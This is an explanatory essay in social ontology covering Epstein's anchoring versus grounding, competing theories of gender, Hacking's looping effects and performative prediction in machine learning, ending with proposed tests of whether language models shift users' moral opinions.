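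Hawley's stronger objection is that even if acceptance is not among the grounds of Billy's being a dollar, it could still ground the frame principle. Anchoring would then be ordinary grounding. Epstein answers that grounding explains particular facts, whereas anchoring explains how a whole type of fact gets its grounds. This seems to describe the difference more than it justifies a new relation. He could give a better answer by returning to the case of Chuck. If the principle about war criminals holds even in a world that ends in 1500, it holds there without the customs and treaties that were supposed to ground it.

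Epstein also argues that if conjunctivism is true, people accept something false. Suppose Americans accept that being issued by the Bureau is enough to ground a note's being a dollar. If their acceptance is also one of the grounds, then being issued by the Bureau is not enough, and they are wrong. If they instead accept a longer principle that mentions their acceptance, they will need a still longer one that mentions their acceptance of that principle, and so on. Hawley replies that people only have to accept that the Bureau's notes are dollars, which is true. Hawley's reply seems right, since few people who use dollars have any opinion about grounding.

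Mari Mikkola's objection is more general. As Epstein reports it, she is sceptical about using grounding in social ontology at all, and doubts that anchoring is philosophically useful. She also takes him to mean that the conditions for a social fact vary from world to world. He replies that the conditions stay fixed and only the facts that meet them vary. To answer her general doubt, he relies on cases like Chuck's, which he thinks show that anyone who counts anchors as grounds will be wrong about which possible worlds some social facts hold in. Even a reader who distrusts grounding can ask what conditions a note must meet to be a dollar, and why those are the conditions.

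### Schaffer's two replies

In *Anchoring as Grounding*, Schaffer (2019) defends conjunctivism while accepting that Chuck is a war criminal. According to Epstein, Schaffer offers two ways to do this.

The first is to reject step 3 by treating "war criminal" as a relation between a person and a rule. Calling Chuck a war criminal then means that his acts violate *our* rule, so its truth depends partly on our world. Schaffer compares this to being taller than Schaffer, which depends partly on Schaffer's height wherever the other person may be. Epstein doubts that ordinary properties work like this. A lamp has to give light, and perhaps somebody must have made it for that purpose, but being a lamp does not seem to be a relation to a set of standards. He also asks which rule applies when another society has its own. When we look for baristas in ancient Egypt, we use our own conditions rather than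 any the Egyptians might have had.

Schaffer's second reply is to reject step 1. On this view, the treaties settle what "war criminal" means, but they do not help explain why Chuck is one. An oak may have been twenty metres tall in the ninth century, although nobody defined the metre until the 1790s, and the definition did not help make the oak that tall. It is natural to think of Chuck's case in the same way.

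Epstein objects that nobody simply defined "war criminal". One article of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, lists war crimes, but another lists further sources of law. He adds that some kinds have no name to define. For example, Americans already had a taboo against eating cats, dogs, rats and most insects before Epstein proposed the term "un-American food" for what they avoid. He argues that a world of only dogs would be full of un-American food, just as a world of only pigs would be full of unkosher food.

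The taboo shows that a category can have boundaries that no definition has set. An anthropologist would have to find them by observing what people refuse to eat. This case is weaker than Chuck's, because it is less clear that a dog in a world without people is food of any kind. Schaffer has his own reason to hesitate over the second reply, which Epstein credits to the philosopher Asya Passinsky. For Schaffer, a kind is socially constructed only if its anchors help explain facts about its members. If anchors only fix the meaning of a word, then legal kinds, races and genders are not socially constructed, and he does not want to accept that.

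### Whether all institutions have the same kind of anchor

Epstein argues that different social kinds are set up in different ways, whereas Hume and Searle each thought that one method sets up all the institutions they were trying to explain. Epstein compares this variety to how words get their meanings. We define some words and introduce others by pointing at a sample or describing one. Similarly, a treaty helps anchor the category of war criminals, while the category of forbidden foods may depend only on habits and reactions. He considers it a trick to join all these methods with "or" and call the result a single method.

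Guala, in *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* (2016), calls the distinction a very important contribution but thinks Epstein misuses it by overlooking the difference between types and tokens. Money is a type of institution, and the dollar is a token, or particular instance, of that type. A note is a dollar because the Bureau issued it, but that is not what makes it money, since euros are money too. Dollars and Roman sestertii are both money because they serve the same functions. Guala points out that confusing types with tokens can have practical consequences. Conservatives argued that contracts between same-sex couples were not marriages because the law's conditions excluded them. In Guala's view, they were right about marriage as Italian law then defined it, but not about marriage in general.

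Guala finds the same ambiguity in the question of whether Genghis Khan was a war criminal. If we are asking whether he met the conditions we use now, the answer is yes. But we might be asking whether his society had an institution like ours that deterred atrocities by threatening to punish the people who commit them. Guala thinks it didn't. Something like it existed by 1474, when a court of the Holy Roman Empire convicted the commander Peter von Hagenbach for the murders, rapes and pillage his troops had committed at Breisach. A social scientist who wants to know whether such threats reduce atrocities needs to answer the second question, and Epstein's test answers only the first.

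Anchors are still needed, and Guala's own scheme lists them separately from grounds at both levels. The grounds for a currency like the dollar are conventional conditions, which are anchored by the fact that they help people predict and coordinate what they do. The grounds for money in general are its functions, and the anchors are mechanisms of the kind Boyd described. Guala disagrees with Epstein instead about whether a single account is enough at each level. He argues that even "war criminal" is a tool for prediction, because someone with that label will probably avoid New York and won't run for president.

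Epstein defended his pluralism in *Replies to Guala and Gallotti* (2016). Guala suggests testing the issue by looking for social entities that have other anchors and that people do not use mainly to make predictions. The unenforced French law against women wearing trousers is a possible example. It was useless for predicting what women would wear or what the police would do, and its enactment long ago, never repealed, seems to have been enough to keep the offence official.

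### What turns on the answer

If Epstein is right, philosophers need a second relation alongside grounding. They must also distinguish cases where the facts that meet our conditions are different from cases where the conditions themselves are different. He admits that adding a second relation requires strong evidence, because one relation would be simpler than two. He also thinks the distinction applies outside society, since something must explain why gold is a real kind with the conditions it has.

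This dispute matters much less to anyone studying a particular institution. Suppose a government reports that burglaries fell by a fifth in a year. Perhaps fewer people broke into buildings, or perhaps legislators stopped counting garden shed break-ins as burglaries. A criminologist has to know which happened, but not whether legislation is an anchor or just another sort of ground. Hawley observes that Epstein's work on social groups in the second half of his book doesn't depend on rejecting conjunctivism either.

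In the 2025 survey, Epstein takes no side on conjunctivism, although he has argued elsewhere that it is false. He lists Guala, Hawley, Schaffer and Sally Haslanger among those who disagree with his earlier argument, and notes that Schaffer and Jenkins accept that it is clearer to keep the two inquiries apart. He also now describes anchors as whatever makes a kind such as *restaurant* "stick out" from countless other possible groupings, such as one made up of all restaurants, all cats and all silver salad forks. Theorists can explain in different ways what makes a kind stick out, for example by saying that it exists while the others don't, or that it supports predictions. This version fits well with Mason's view that people do not decide the essence of money, because a society may settle which grouping matters in its dealings without settling what that grouping is.

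The distinction also separates two kinds of complaint about categories that some people impose on others. Hawley notes that the people who anchor a status may not belong to the group that has it. Under apartheid, white legislators set the conditions for racial categories and black people met them. Someone who protested that officials had put her in the wrong category was disputing whether she met the conditions. If she protested that the category should not exist, she was objecting to what the legislators had done, and her objection would apply even if officials had classified everyone correctly.

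## How to define a disputed social kind: gender

Apartheid law specified what made a person officially white, but the law cannot settle in the same way what makes someone a woman or a man. Some philosophers think gender depends on a person's body, some on how other people treat that person, and some on the person's own sense of who they are. Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, argues that gender and race are both real and social.

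She uses "female" and "male" for kinds of body, and "woman" and "man" for social positions that people occupy because of how others interpret their bodies. On her view, being interpreted this way is part of what it is to be a woman or a man, so gender depends on minds constitutively and not just causally.

### Haslanger's three conditions

On Haslanger's definition, a person is a woman if and only if:

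1. people regularly, and for the most part, observe or imagine that she has bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction;
2. according to the dominant ideology of her society, these features mean that she ought to occupy certain kinds of social position, which are in fact subordinate; and
3. her meeting the first two conditions plays a role in her subordination in at least one respect.

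The definition of a man is the same, except that the features are male and the positions are privileged.

Condition 1 concerns what people believe about a body, so someone can meet it without having a female body. The "ideology" in condition 2 is a widely shared picture of the world that people use to justify how they treat one another. It need not describe the positions as inferior. For example, people may call raising children the noblest work even though those who do it have no income of their own. Condition 3 does not require anyone to intend harm. Haslanger follows the philosophers Marilyn Frye and Iris Young, who hold that oppression often results from the unconscious assumptions of well-meaning people and from the ordinary working of markets and bureaucracies.

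Suppose Ruth works in a bank. Her colleagues see that she is female, so she meets condition 1. Most people in her society think anyone who can bear children belongs in a job she can easily leave. Those jobs are badly paid and carry no authority, so she meets condition 2. If the managers promote less able men ahead of her for that reason, she also meets condition 3. She would still meet it if she inherited a fortune, because one respect is enough. But if they pass her over only because she makes mistakes in the accounts, that decision doesn't count toward condition 3.

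Byrne, in *Are Women Adult Human Females?*, discusses a harder case. In 2003 the writer Norah Vincent decided to try living as a man and joined an all-male bowling team as "Ned". Haslanger also defines what it is to *function* as a woman or a man in a context, by applying the three conditions to that context alone. Vincent's teammates took her body to be male, so she did not function as a woman at the bowling alley. If nearly everyone she met had gone on taking her for a man, she would have stopped being a woman in Haslanger's sense, even though her body had not changed. Byrne thinks she remained a woman throughout.

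Haslanger's own example of a change of context is that police in the United States may single out Black men for violence because they are Black and male. A Black man in that situation does not function as a man, since being male brings him no privilege. He does not function as a woman either, because nobody takes his body to be female.

Her definition of race has a similar structure. People *racialise* a group when they take certain bodily features as evidence of ancestry in a particular region, and this contributes to the group's subordination or privilege. In the United States, the Irish and the Italians were once racialised but no longer are.

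### Asking what a concept is for

Haslanger reached these definitions in an unusual way, by asking what purpose a concept of gender should serve and which concept would serve it best. She later called this method *ameliorative*, because it aims to improve our concepts. A philosopher could instead ask what people have in mind when they say "woman", or investigate what the people they call women have in common.

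She wants to fight injustice, so she looks for a concept that helps identify and explain persistent inequalities between females and males, even though these take different forms. A Chinese woman of the 1790s and an American woman of the 1990s may have shared no social role, but both could be subordinate in ways that people justified by the women's sex.

Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, uses a school rule to show how the concept people follow in practice can differ from the one they think they have. Her son's school counted pupils as tardy if they arrived after the bell at 8:25. One Wednesday morning he told her not to worry about being late, because on Wednesdays his teacher didn't hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period. The *manifest* concept of tardiness, which people would state if asked, was arriving after the bell. The *operative* concept, which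 the classroom's practice followed, allowed more time on Wednesdays. An ameliorative inquiry looks for a *target* concept, the one people ought to use. If the rule exists to stop pupils missing lessons, the target might be arriving too late to follow the lesson.

In 2000, Haslanger offered her definition of "woman" only as a target. She said she was not prepared to defend the claim that ordinary talk about gender is really about these social positions, and that she would use a different word if somebody else insisted on keeping "woman". By 2005 she was arguing that her definition might be closer to ordinary talk than she had suggested.

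### Whether "woman" works like "water"

That argument relies on *semantic externalism*, the view that a word can refer to what unites its instances even if speakers misdescribe it. People who knew no chemistry were talking about H₂O when they said "water", because the liquid in their rivers and cups was H₂O. Haslanger extends this view to social words, which she says can refer to an *objective type*, a group whose members have more in common than a random collection would. They may have their relations to other people in common.

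Haslanger imagines a community in which many people think "evergreen" means a plant with needles. Its gardeners use the word to distinguish plants that keep their leaves all winter from plants that don't, so they apply it to hollies and rhododendrons too. She thinks people who restrict the word to plants with needles are wrong about what evergreens are. Similarly, people may think "woman" describes a natural difference when they are using it to track a social one.

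One objection is that "woman" may not work like "water". People accept a chemist's correction about what water is because they meant "this stuff, whatever it turns out to be". Suppose that competent speakers treat a biological basis as a requirement for being a woman or belonging to a race. If they learned that only a social pattern united these people, they should conclude that there are no women or races, just as people concluded that there are no witches. Haslanger would reply that what a word refers to depends more on what the cases have in common than on speakers' ideas about it, and that ideology can mislead people about what they are talking about. But this reply works only if the speakers' requirement is a belief that evidence could correct, which is the point in dispute.

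Haslanger's other example shows how hard the dispute can be to settle. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a student could receive an "incomplete" for a course only after submitting 80% of the work. She imagines that teachers often grant incompletes to students who have submitted less, while each teacher thinks the others follow the rule. Strict teachers will call these incompletes mistakes, and lenient ones will say they show what an incomplete really is. Externalists cannot settle this disagreement by looking for what the genuine cases have in common, because they must first know which cases are genuine.

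Haslanger notes that the same examples usually belong to several types, and suggests that a word may by default refer to the most unified one. The people speakers would pick as typical women often share a kind of social position, but they are also nearly all adult human females. The biological type seems at least as unified as the social one, so by her own rule "woman" may refer to the biological type. Her case about race is stronger, because no racial genes produce the physical and cultural patterns that people associate with races. Externalism is an answer to critics who try to refute Haslanger just by reporting what people have in mind, but it doesn't show that "woman" already refers to a social position.

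### Whether a political aim can lead to a discovery

Even readers who accept the method may doubt that a definition chosen for its political uses can tell us what the world is like. In *Realism and social structure*, Barnes (2016) replies that Haslanger is best understood as a realist. On this reading, Haslanger is describing something that exists, and political aims only help determine what her theory has to explain.

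Barnes compares social structures to wheel ruts. Wagons make ruts in a dirt road by repeatedly taking the same path, and the ruts then make it hard to drive anywhere else. The ruts would not exist without the wagons, but a driver cannot remove them by changing her mind. At Ruth's bank, managers might stop believing that women should do clerical work but keep a rule that nobody may run a branch without twenty years of unbroken service. People who had taken time off to have children would still lose promotions.

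Barnes gives several reasons for reading Haslanger this way. A theory of gender can clearly be both politically effective and false, which would be impossible if the correct theory were simply the most useful one. Barnes suggests that the belief that women share an essence may once have been an example. Haslanger also objects to biological theories of gender because she thinks they misdescribe society, not only because of their bad effects. Barnes adds that injustice is part of what a theory of gender has to explain, so asking whether a theory explains it is an ordinary test, not wishful thinking. She also quotes Haslanger, who said in 2014 that she was offering "a theory of what gender is".

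This reply works if we separate the choice of question from the answer. Someone may study cancer because she wants to cure it and still be wrong about what causes it. Haslanger's theory can also be tested. Suppose researchers send employers identical applications, half from "Emily" and half from "James". The employers never see a body, so the theory implies that if they hold the usual beliefs about females, Emily will get fewer interviews. If Emily did as well as James in such tests, and disadvantages followed people's actual bodies whatever others believed about them, then condition 1 would pick out the wrong feature.

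Barnes accepts that some disadvantages are closely tied to the kind of body a person has, including poor care for endometriosis and inadequate maternity leave. As Barnes reads her, Haslanger thinks gender divisions cause these disadvantages rather than result from them. That causal claim needs its own evidence. A female who lives as a man may have as much trouble getting treatment for endometriosis as a female whom everyone recognises as a woman.

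### Females who are not women

Haslanger's definition implies that a female whom nobody subordinates because of her sex is not a woman. She doubts there are many such people but accepts the result. She wants the category for studying oppression, so leaving out females who aren't oppressed is no more a defect than leaving healthy people out of a patient register.

It also follows that ending this kind of oppression would end womanhood. Haslanger welcomes this and says feminism should aim for a day when there are no more women, though there would still be females. The idea sounds less strange when we compare it with the abolition of slavery, after which former slaves lived on as free people. People would still need the word "woman" to understand the past, as historians now need "spinster".

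But many people value being women and do not regard it as an injury. Haslanger knows this and says she is calling on people to reject what seemed to be positive identities. She also defines gender more broadly than "man" and "woman", so that a just society could have genders without a hierarchy. For example, such a society might give medical entitlements to people who can become pregnant.

Building subordination into the definition also creates a problem for research, because it makes the statement that women are subordinate true by definition. Researchers could not discover it by studying women. They would have to ask instead how many females meet the three conditions, and what else is true of those who do. Haslanger's wording makes this easy to overlook, because "women are subordinate" still sounds like a finding.

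### Trans women and gender identity

The people whom the definition leaves out are not all free of oppression. Jenkins (2016), in *Amelioration and inclusion*, argues that it marginalises trans women, people whom others categorised as male at birth and who later came to identify as women. To show this, she describes four situations:

| How others respond to a trans woman | Does she function as a woman on Haslanger's definition? |
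|---|---|
| She does not present as a woman, and people take her for a man | No |
| She presents as a woman, but people see her as a man pretending | No, even if they mistreat her for it |
| People accept her as a woman because they think she has female bodily features | Yes, if this contributes to her subordination |
| People accept her as a woman whatever her body is like | No, even if they subordinate her as a woman |

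On Haslanger's account, being a woman requires functioning as one most of the time, so many trans women would not count. Jenkins assumes, without arguing for it, that trans women are women. Haslanger could answer that describing an oppressive system is not endorsing it, and that exclusion from a subordinate class may not be an insult. Jenkins replies that Haslanger treats social class as the central sense of gender, so many trans women would be women only in a secondary sense.

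She also shows that changing condition 1 to require that people observe or imagine a female gender identity would not help. The revised condition would still exclude the trans woman in the first situation, because nobody around her suspects that she has one. Jenkins therefore proposes two concepts of equal importance. *Gender as class* is close to Haslanger's definition and concerns how the dominant ideology positions a person. *Gender as identity* concerns how the person takes up such a position herself.

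On this account, someone's gender as class should predict how strangers and employers treat her, while her gender as identity should help predict things that this treatment doesn't. For example, colleagues may treat a trans woman exactly as they treat the men in the office, but she may still feel personally insulted when one of them insults women. If knowing people's identities never improved such predictions, gender as identity would not help explain anything. Jenkins could still keep the concept, because she also wants it as a way to respect how people identify.

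Kirk-Giannini combines the two elements differently in *How to solve the gender inclusion problem*. On this theory, identity determines the gender of anyone who has a gender identity, and social position determines everyone else's. The trans woman in the first situation is therefore a woman, and a baby too young to have a gender identity can still have a gender. But two people can then belong to the same gender for different reasons, so someone who knows only that a person is a woman is less able to predict how others treat her.

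### Gender as a status that others confer

Ásta's theory that other people's attitudes confer some properties can also apply to gender. According to Marques's (2017) summary of the general idea in *The Relevance of Causal Social Construction*, people in a given context care about some feature and confer constraints and opportunities on anyone they take to have it. The feature might be a certain kind of body in one setting and how someone presents herself in another.

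This theory handles Jenkins's fourth situation better than Haslanger's definition because the feature need not be bodily. It also doesn't require subordination, so gender could survive in a society where the constraints on women and men were different but equally light. The theory predicts that someone's gender can change when she walks from her office to a friend's house, if people there are looking for a different feature.

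Constraints that remain when nobody's attitudes support them would be evidence against Ásta's theory. The rule at Ruth's bank is an example, since it blocks promotions whatever the managers think of the people affected. Ásta could reply that the rule is only an obstacle, and that gender is the status people already had when they first encountered it. Barnes groups Ásta's theory with views that people project social categories onto the world, and contrasts it with Haslanger's emphasis on structures. But the two can be compatible, since attitudes might confer a status in everyday encounters while rules and institutions preserve its effects.

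### "Woman" as a biological kind

Byrne rejects all of these accounts. He argues that someone is a woman if and only if she is an adult human female, and that this would hold in any possible society. The argument he finds perhaps most compelling is that English has words for the adult females of many species, such as "doe", "mare" and "vixen". He thinks it would be astonishing if English had no such word for our own species, and that "woman" is the only candidate.

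Another of his examples is Mitochondrial Eve, the most recent common ancestor of all living people through the female line. She lived in Africa more than 100,000 years ago, and we know nothing about how others treated her or how she saw herself. Yet we know that she was a woman. Byrne's definition explains how, because we know that she was an adult human female. The accounts disagree about her and about several other people:

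| | Haslanger | Ásta | Jenkins | Byrne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vincent, among teammates who take her for a man** | Does not function as a woman there | Has a man's status there | Probably a woman by identity, but not by class there | Woman |
| **A trans woman whom everyone takes for a man** | Not a woman | Has a man's status | Woman by identity only | Not a woman |
| **A female whom nobody subordinates for her sex** | Not a woman | Woman, if others give her that status | Woman, if she identifies as one | Woman |
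| **Mitochondrial Eve** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Woman |

Byrne's view would be false if some woman were not an adult human female, or if some adult human female were not a woman. Some critics offer people who are neither male nor female as counterexamples. Byrne answers that it can be right to treat someone as a woman even if she isn't one. He adds that if such people are women because of their biology, "woman" still names a biological kind, though a more complicated one. *Trans Women, Cis Women, Alien Women, and Robot Women Are Women* (2023) offers other counterexamples and concludes that women need not be human.

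Trans women are the most important proposed counterexample to Byrne's view. Byrne objects that his critics assume that trans women are women, which is part of what is in dispute. But his critics can reply that he also assumes disputed verdicts about trans people. Heartsilver (2021) argues in *Deflating Byrne's "Are Women Adult Human Females?"* that Byrne's arguments give no reason to doubt that trans women are women.

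In *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender*, Dembroff (2021) takes Byrne to assume that only one meaning of "woman" matters to the philosophical question. If the word has a social meaning as well as a biological one, the example of Mitochondrial Eve shows only that we sometimes use the biological one. Byrne denies that "woman" is ambiguous in this way, saying it fails the standard tests for ambiguity. This disagreement is about language, so evidence about how people use and understand the word is relevant to it.

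Such evidence does not bear directly on whether Haslanger has found a social kind. Byrne sees no conflict between his view and her 2000 proposal, because she was recommending a new meaning for the word. They disagree only if she claims to reveal what the word already means. He could accept that Emily gets fewer interviews because of what employers imagine about her body. Haslanger could accept that a doctor who wants to know which patients might have endometriosis should ask about their bodies, not about how employers see them.

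## How to check whether classifying people changes the kind

Suppose Ruth and other women at a bank learn that it rarely promotes women, and they stop applying for senior posts. A manager who counts the applications may conclude that women have little interest in senior posts. His count is accurate, but few women apply partly because of how the bank treats them. Anyone who studies a social kind can run into this problem, because people often know how others classify them and may change as a result.

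In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2006) calls the people whom researchers classify "moving targets". He describes a *looping effect*, in which a classification changes the people it applies to, and those changes lead experts to revise the classification. In earlier work he called kinds with this feature *interactive* and contrasted them with *indifferent* kinds such as quarks, which stay the same whatever physicists call them.

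### How multiple personality grew

One of Hacking's main examples is multiple personality, a diagnosis for people who seemed to have several separate selves. Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, breaks the process into five stages, which fit Hacking's history like this:

1. Around 1970, after a few sensational cases, some psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality.
2. They treated unhappy patients as multiples, and drawing out further personalities became part of the therapy.
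3. Some patients came to think of themselves as multiples. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be bars for multiples as there were gay bars, but in 1991 he visited one.
4. The patients acquired new features. At first each had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. When psychiatrists proposed early sexual abuse as the cause, patients produced memories of it.
5. Psychiatrists added the new features to the standard symptoms, so later patients met a different diagnosis.

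Psychiatrists later changed the name of multiple personality disorder to dissociative identity disorder. They no longer expect patients to have completely distinct personalities, and patients no longer have them.

Other things besides the name contributed to this. Hacking lists the clinics, television talk shows and weekend courses that spread the diagnosis, and the experts who taught it. He mentions a doctor in Ontario who asked any patient claiming multiple personalities for her health insurance card, and would treat only the person named on it. Hacking thinks such a patient would probably become a very different kind of person from one whose doctor believed in the diagnosis.

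This does not mean that psychiatrists invented the patients' suffering. Hacking distinguishes the claim that there were no multiples in 1955 from the claim that being a multiple was not yet a way to live and understand oneself. Believers in the diagnosis reject the first claim because they think multiples existed undiagnosed, but they can accept the second. Hacking accepts only the second kind of claim about autism. He thinks there were autistic children before Leo Kanner named the condition in 1943, but that nobody could live as a "high-functioning" autistic adult until well after the diagnosis existed.

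People may also resist a classification. In one of Khalidi's examples, people classed as child abusers reject the label and change their behaviour until it no longer applies. He calls a kind self-fulfilling when people come to fit the classification and self-defeating when their reaction makes it inaccurate.

### Reactions that leave the category alone

Hacking concluded that the targets of the social sciences are always moving. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, replies that this conclusion conflates *classificatory feedback* with looping effects. Classificatory feedback is the effect of a classification on the person classified. Learning that one has HIV, for example, may cause great distress and change how one lives, but doctors do not have to revise what they mean by HIV or how they test for it. A looping effect also requires that a significant number of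 people change in the same way and that the change make the old classification inadequate.

Depression falls between HIV and multiple personality. A large cross-cultural study found a common core of symptoms, including sadness, anxiety and lack of energy. But people in China more typically express depression through complaints such as headaches and dizziness, and people in Western societies through guilt. Tsou suggests that looping may produce such subtypes while the general category stays the same. Fagerberg (2022), in *Reactive natural kinds and varieties of dependence*, asks whether a disease itself reacts to classification or is only associated with a social kind that does. The virus does not react to a diagnosis, but the role of "HIV patient" may change a great deal.

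Tsou's distinction is sound, but he also holds that a category supports robust predictions only if its members share some intrinsic properties, such as biological ones. That seems too strict, because knowing whether people are married helps predict their budgets, even though married people need not have any biological property in common.

### Loops in plants and animals

Khalidi argues that looping doesn't distinguish social kinds from the kinds that natural scientists study, because some of those loop too. People picked out some wolves as tamer than others and bred from the tamest over many generations. This produced dogs, and people then needed new categories for dogs and their breeds. The philosopher James Bogen gives the example of marijuana, which growers cultivated differently once governments classed it as an illegal drug. Tsou adds that the plants changed so much that botanists now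 disagree about whether cannabis is one species or several.

Hacking's answer to cases like these was that when doctors classify tuberculosis bacilli as harmful and develop a vaccine, the vaccine, not the words, kills the bacilli. Khalidi replies that words alone rarely change people either. Psychiatrists changed their patients by treating them in ways guided by the diagnosis.

Hacking also pointed out that microbes, unlike people, do not know what anyone is doing to them. But he accepted that women refugees who speak no English can acquire the characteristics of the category "woman refugee" without knowing the term. If looping requires no more awareness than that, dogs may have enough, since they respond to training. Hacking could define looping to require more awareness, but then it would be trivially true that only human kinds loop. By 2006 he had given up the idea that interactive kinds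 form a distinct class.

A loop is a reason to ask what the kind would have been like without the classification, but it doesn't show that the kind is unreal. Dogs are real, even though the way people classify them has changed them too.

### Loops that keep a kind stable

Ruth's bank shows that feedback need not change the kind. Managers expect few women to apply, women expect to fail and don't apply, and the next count confirms what the managers thought. Mallon's account of social roles describes loops like this one, and Khalidi credits him with the general point that looping sometimes stabilises a kind.

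Guala reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of rules in equilibrium. According to Hédoin's *Toward a Naturalistic Philosophy of Institutions*, Guala accepts that beliefs affect institutions causally, because when several equilibria are possible, people's beliefs help determine which one they reach. A notice in Radford's camp announcing that cigarettes were the currency might have become true by making prisoners more willing to accept them. Guala doesn't think this threatens realism, since the prisoners could still be wrong about how their currency works.

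Stabilising loops are harder to notice than the loop around multiple personality because nothing seems to change. Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, argues that the mechanisms behind such patterns of change and stability are systematically difficult to understand and predict. A researcher who sees the same low number of women applicants for thirty years may mistake it for a fact about women and expect it to persist after a reform that would end it.

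### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine learning has a formal version of the problem. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In ordinary machine learning, developers fit a model to data that the model does not affect. In the performative setting, each model θ (theta) produces its own data once people use it. If D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using θ, a model θ\* is *performatively stable* when

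θ\* minimises the expected loss of θ on data from D(θ\*).

The loss measures how badly a model predicts. The definition compares θ\* with other models on the data that θ\* itself produces. If no other model fits those data better, retraining on them gives θ\* back. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the definition by making the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its internal parameters. This suits cases where people see only the predictions.

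Suppose a newspaper publishes a monthly estimate of how many of a town's residents disapprove of leaving a dog alone all day. Without any published figure, 30% would disapprove. But some residents are influenced by what they think others believe, so when the newspaper publishes an estimate x, actual disapproval becomes

0.3 + 0.4x.

The newspaper starts with a correct estimate of 30%. Each month it surveys the town and publishes the result as its next estimate.

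| Month | Published estimate | Actual disapproval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 42% |
| 2 | 42% | 46.8% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 48.7% | 49.5% |

The figures approach 50%, because an estimate of 50% produces an outcome of 50% (0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5). From then on the newspaper's estimate is right every month, but 20 of those 50 percentage points exist only because the newspaper publishes it. Half the residents really do disapprove, but the newspaper would be wrong to say that it had merely measured their opinion.

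### When retraining settles down

Retraining does not always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues' condition is roughly that the loss must vary smoothly and the data must respond only weakly to changes in the model, compared with how sharply the loss distinguishes the best model from its neighbours. In the town, this means that raising the published estimate by one point must move opinion by less than one point. It moves opinion by 0.4 of a point, so the distance from 50% shrinks to 0.4 of its previous size each month.

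Now suppose the residents are more suggestible and actual disapproval is −0.1 + 1.2x, within the limits of 0% and 100%. An estimate of 50% would still be accurate. But an estimate of 45% leads to 44%, then 42.8%, and so on down until nobody disapproves, while an estimate of 55% leads to 56%, then 57.2%, and so on up until everyone does. All three end points are stable in the formal sense, but the first estimate determines which one the town reaches, and retraining reaches 50% only if it starts there.

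*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers a wider range of methods than earlier work. It shows that an algorithm that keeps learning as data arrive converges to performative stability if it has *sublinear regret*, meaning that its average loss over time becomes no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. We should therefore expect many learning systems to end up fitting the data they help to produce, so a good fit is weak evidence that a system has left its subject unchanged.

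### Stable is not the same as best

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) sets out a second standard. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data its own use would produce. An optimal model's loss is never higher than a stable model's and may be much lower.

To see how they can differ, suppose the newspaper tries to predict each resident's answer, counting disapproval as 1 and anything else as 0. Its loss is the average squared difference between the published number and the answers. Suppose the share who disapprove is now 0.15 + 0.7x. Retraining again approaches 50%, because 0.7 is less than 1. At 50%, every answer is 0.5 away from the estimate, so the loss is 0.5² = 0.25. If the newspaper published 0% instead, only 15% of residents would disapprove. It would be wrong by 1 about them and right about everyone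 else, for a loss of 0.15. Publishing 100% would also give a loss of 0.15. The loss is highest at 50%, the figure that retraining approaches.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) reports this possibility in general form: methods that look for stable models can converge to one with the greatest performative loss. In the town, looking for the optimal model instead would reward the newspaper for pushing residents towards agreement, because people who agree are easier to predict. The estimate of 0% is also false. Neither stability nor optimality measures success if the aim is to learn what residents think without interference.

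### Telling discovery from feedback

The simplest check is to compare the newspaper's figures with data from before it began publishing. A survey from the previous year would show 30%. This comparison doesn't prove that the newspaper caused the rise, since a documentary about lonely dogs might have appeared at the same time. The researcher also needs to check that the category has stayed the same. *Making Up People*, the London Review of Books version of Hacking's lecture, notes that an early survey in Camberwell found 4.5 autistic children per 10,000, while a 2006 report gave 57 per 10,000 in the United States. Experts disagreed about whether autism had become more common or they had widened the definition and become more alert to cases.

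Withholding the prediction from some readers is a better test. If the newspaper leaves the estimate out of copies sold in randomly chosen districts, and disapproval stays at 30% there but reaches 50% elsewhere, publication accounts for the difference. But people talk to their neighbours, and if this raises disapproval in the districts without the estimate to 36%, the comparison gives an effect of 14 points when the true effect is 20. Comparing separate towns instead of districts within one town would reduce this error.

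The researcher can also vary the figure people read. Under the original formula, an estimate of 40% would produce 46% disapproval and an estimate of 60% would produce 54%. Dividing the 8-point difference in opinion by the 20-point difference in the estimate recovers the 0.4. At least one of these estimates would be false, and publishing it would deceive people. The newspaper could instead choose between true figures, such as the share who disapprove in the town and the share in the whole country.

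Some cases allow only weaker comparisons. Psychiatrists could hardly withhold a diagnosis at random from people who need treatment. They could compare patients of doctors who accepted multiple personality with patients of doctors who, like the one in Ontario, did not. But patients partly choose their doctors, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Language models that answer moral questions need the same checks. If a model's verdicts match its users' opinions, the model may have learned those opinions from human writing, or the users may have adopted its verdicts. Researchers could ask people to judge a set of cases, show the model's verdicts to a random half of the people, and ask everyone again a month later. For cases that divide the public evenly, they could show some people a verdict in favour and others a verdict against. If people's later judgments follow whichever verdict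 they saw, the model is changing the opinions it appears to predict. The loop would be complete only if developers then trained a later model on writing that reflects the changed judgments. Text written before the first model's release would then be the closest equivalent to the survey that found 30%.

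## Whether moral goodness is a property cluster

A newspaper that publishes estimates of public opinion can change how many residents disapprove of leaving a dog alone all day. Few people would say it also changes whether leaving the dog is wrong. Moral realists try to explain what we can be right or wrong about in such cases, besides other people's opinions. One answer is *moral naturalism*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) defines as the version of moral realism on which moral facts are natural facts.

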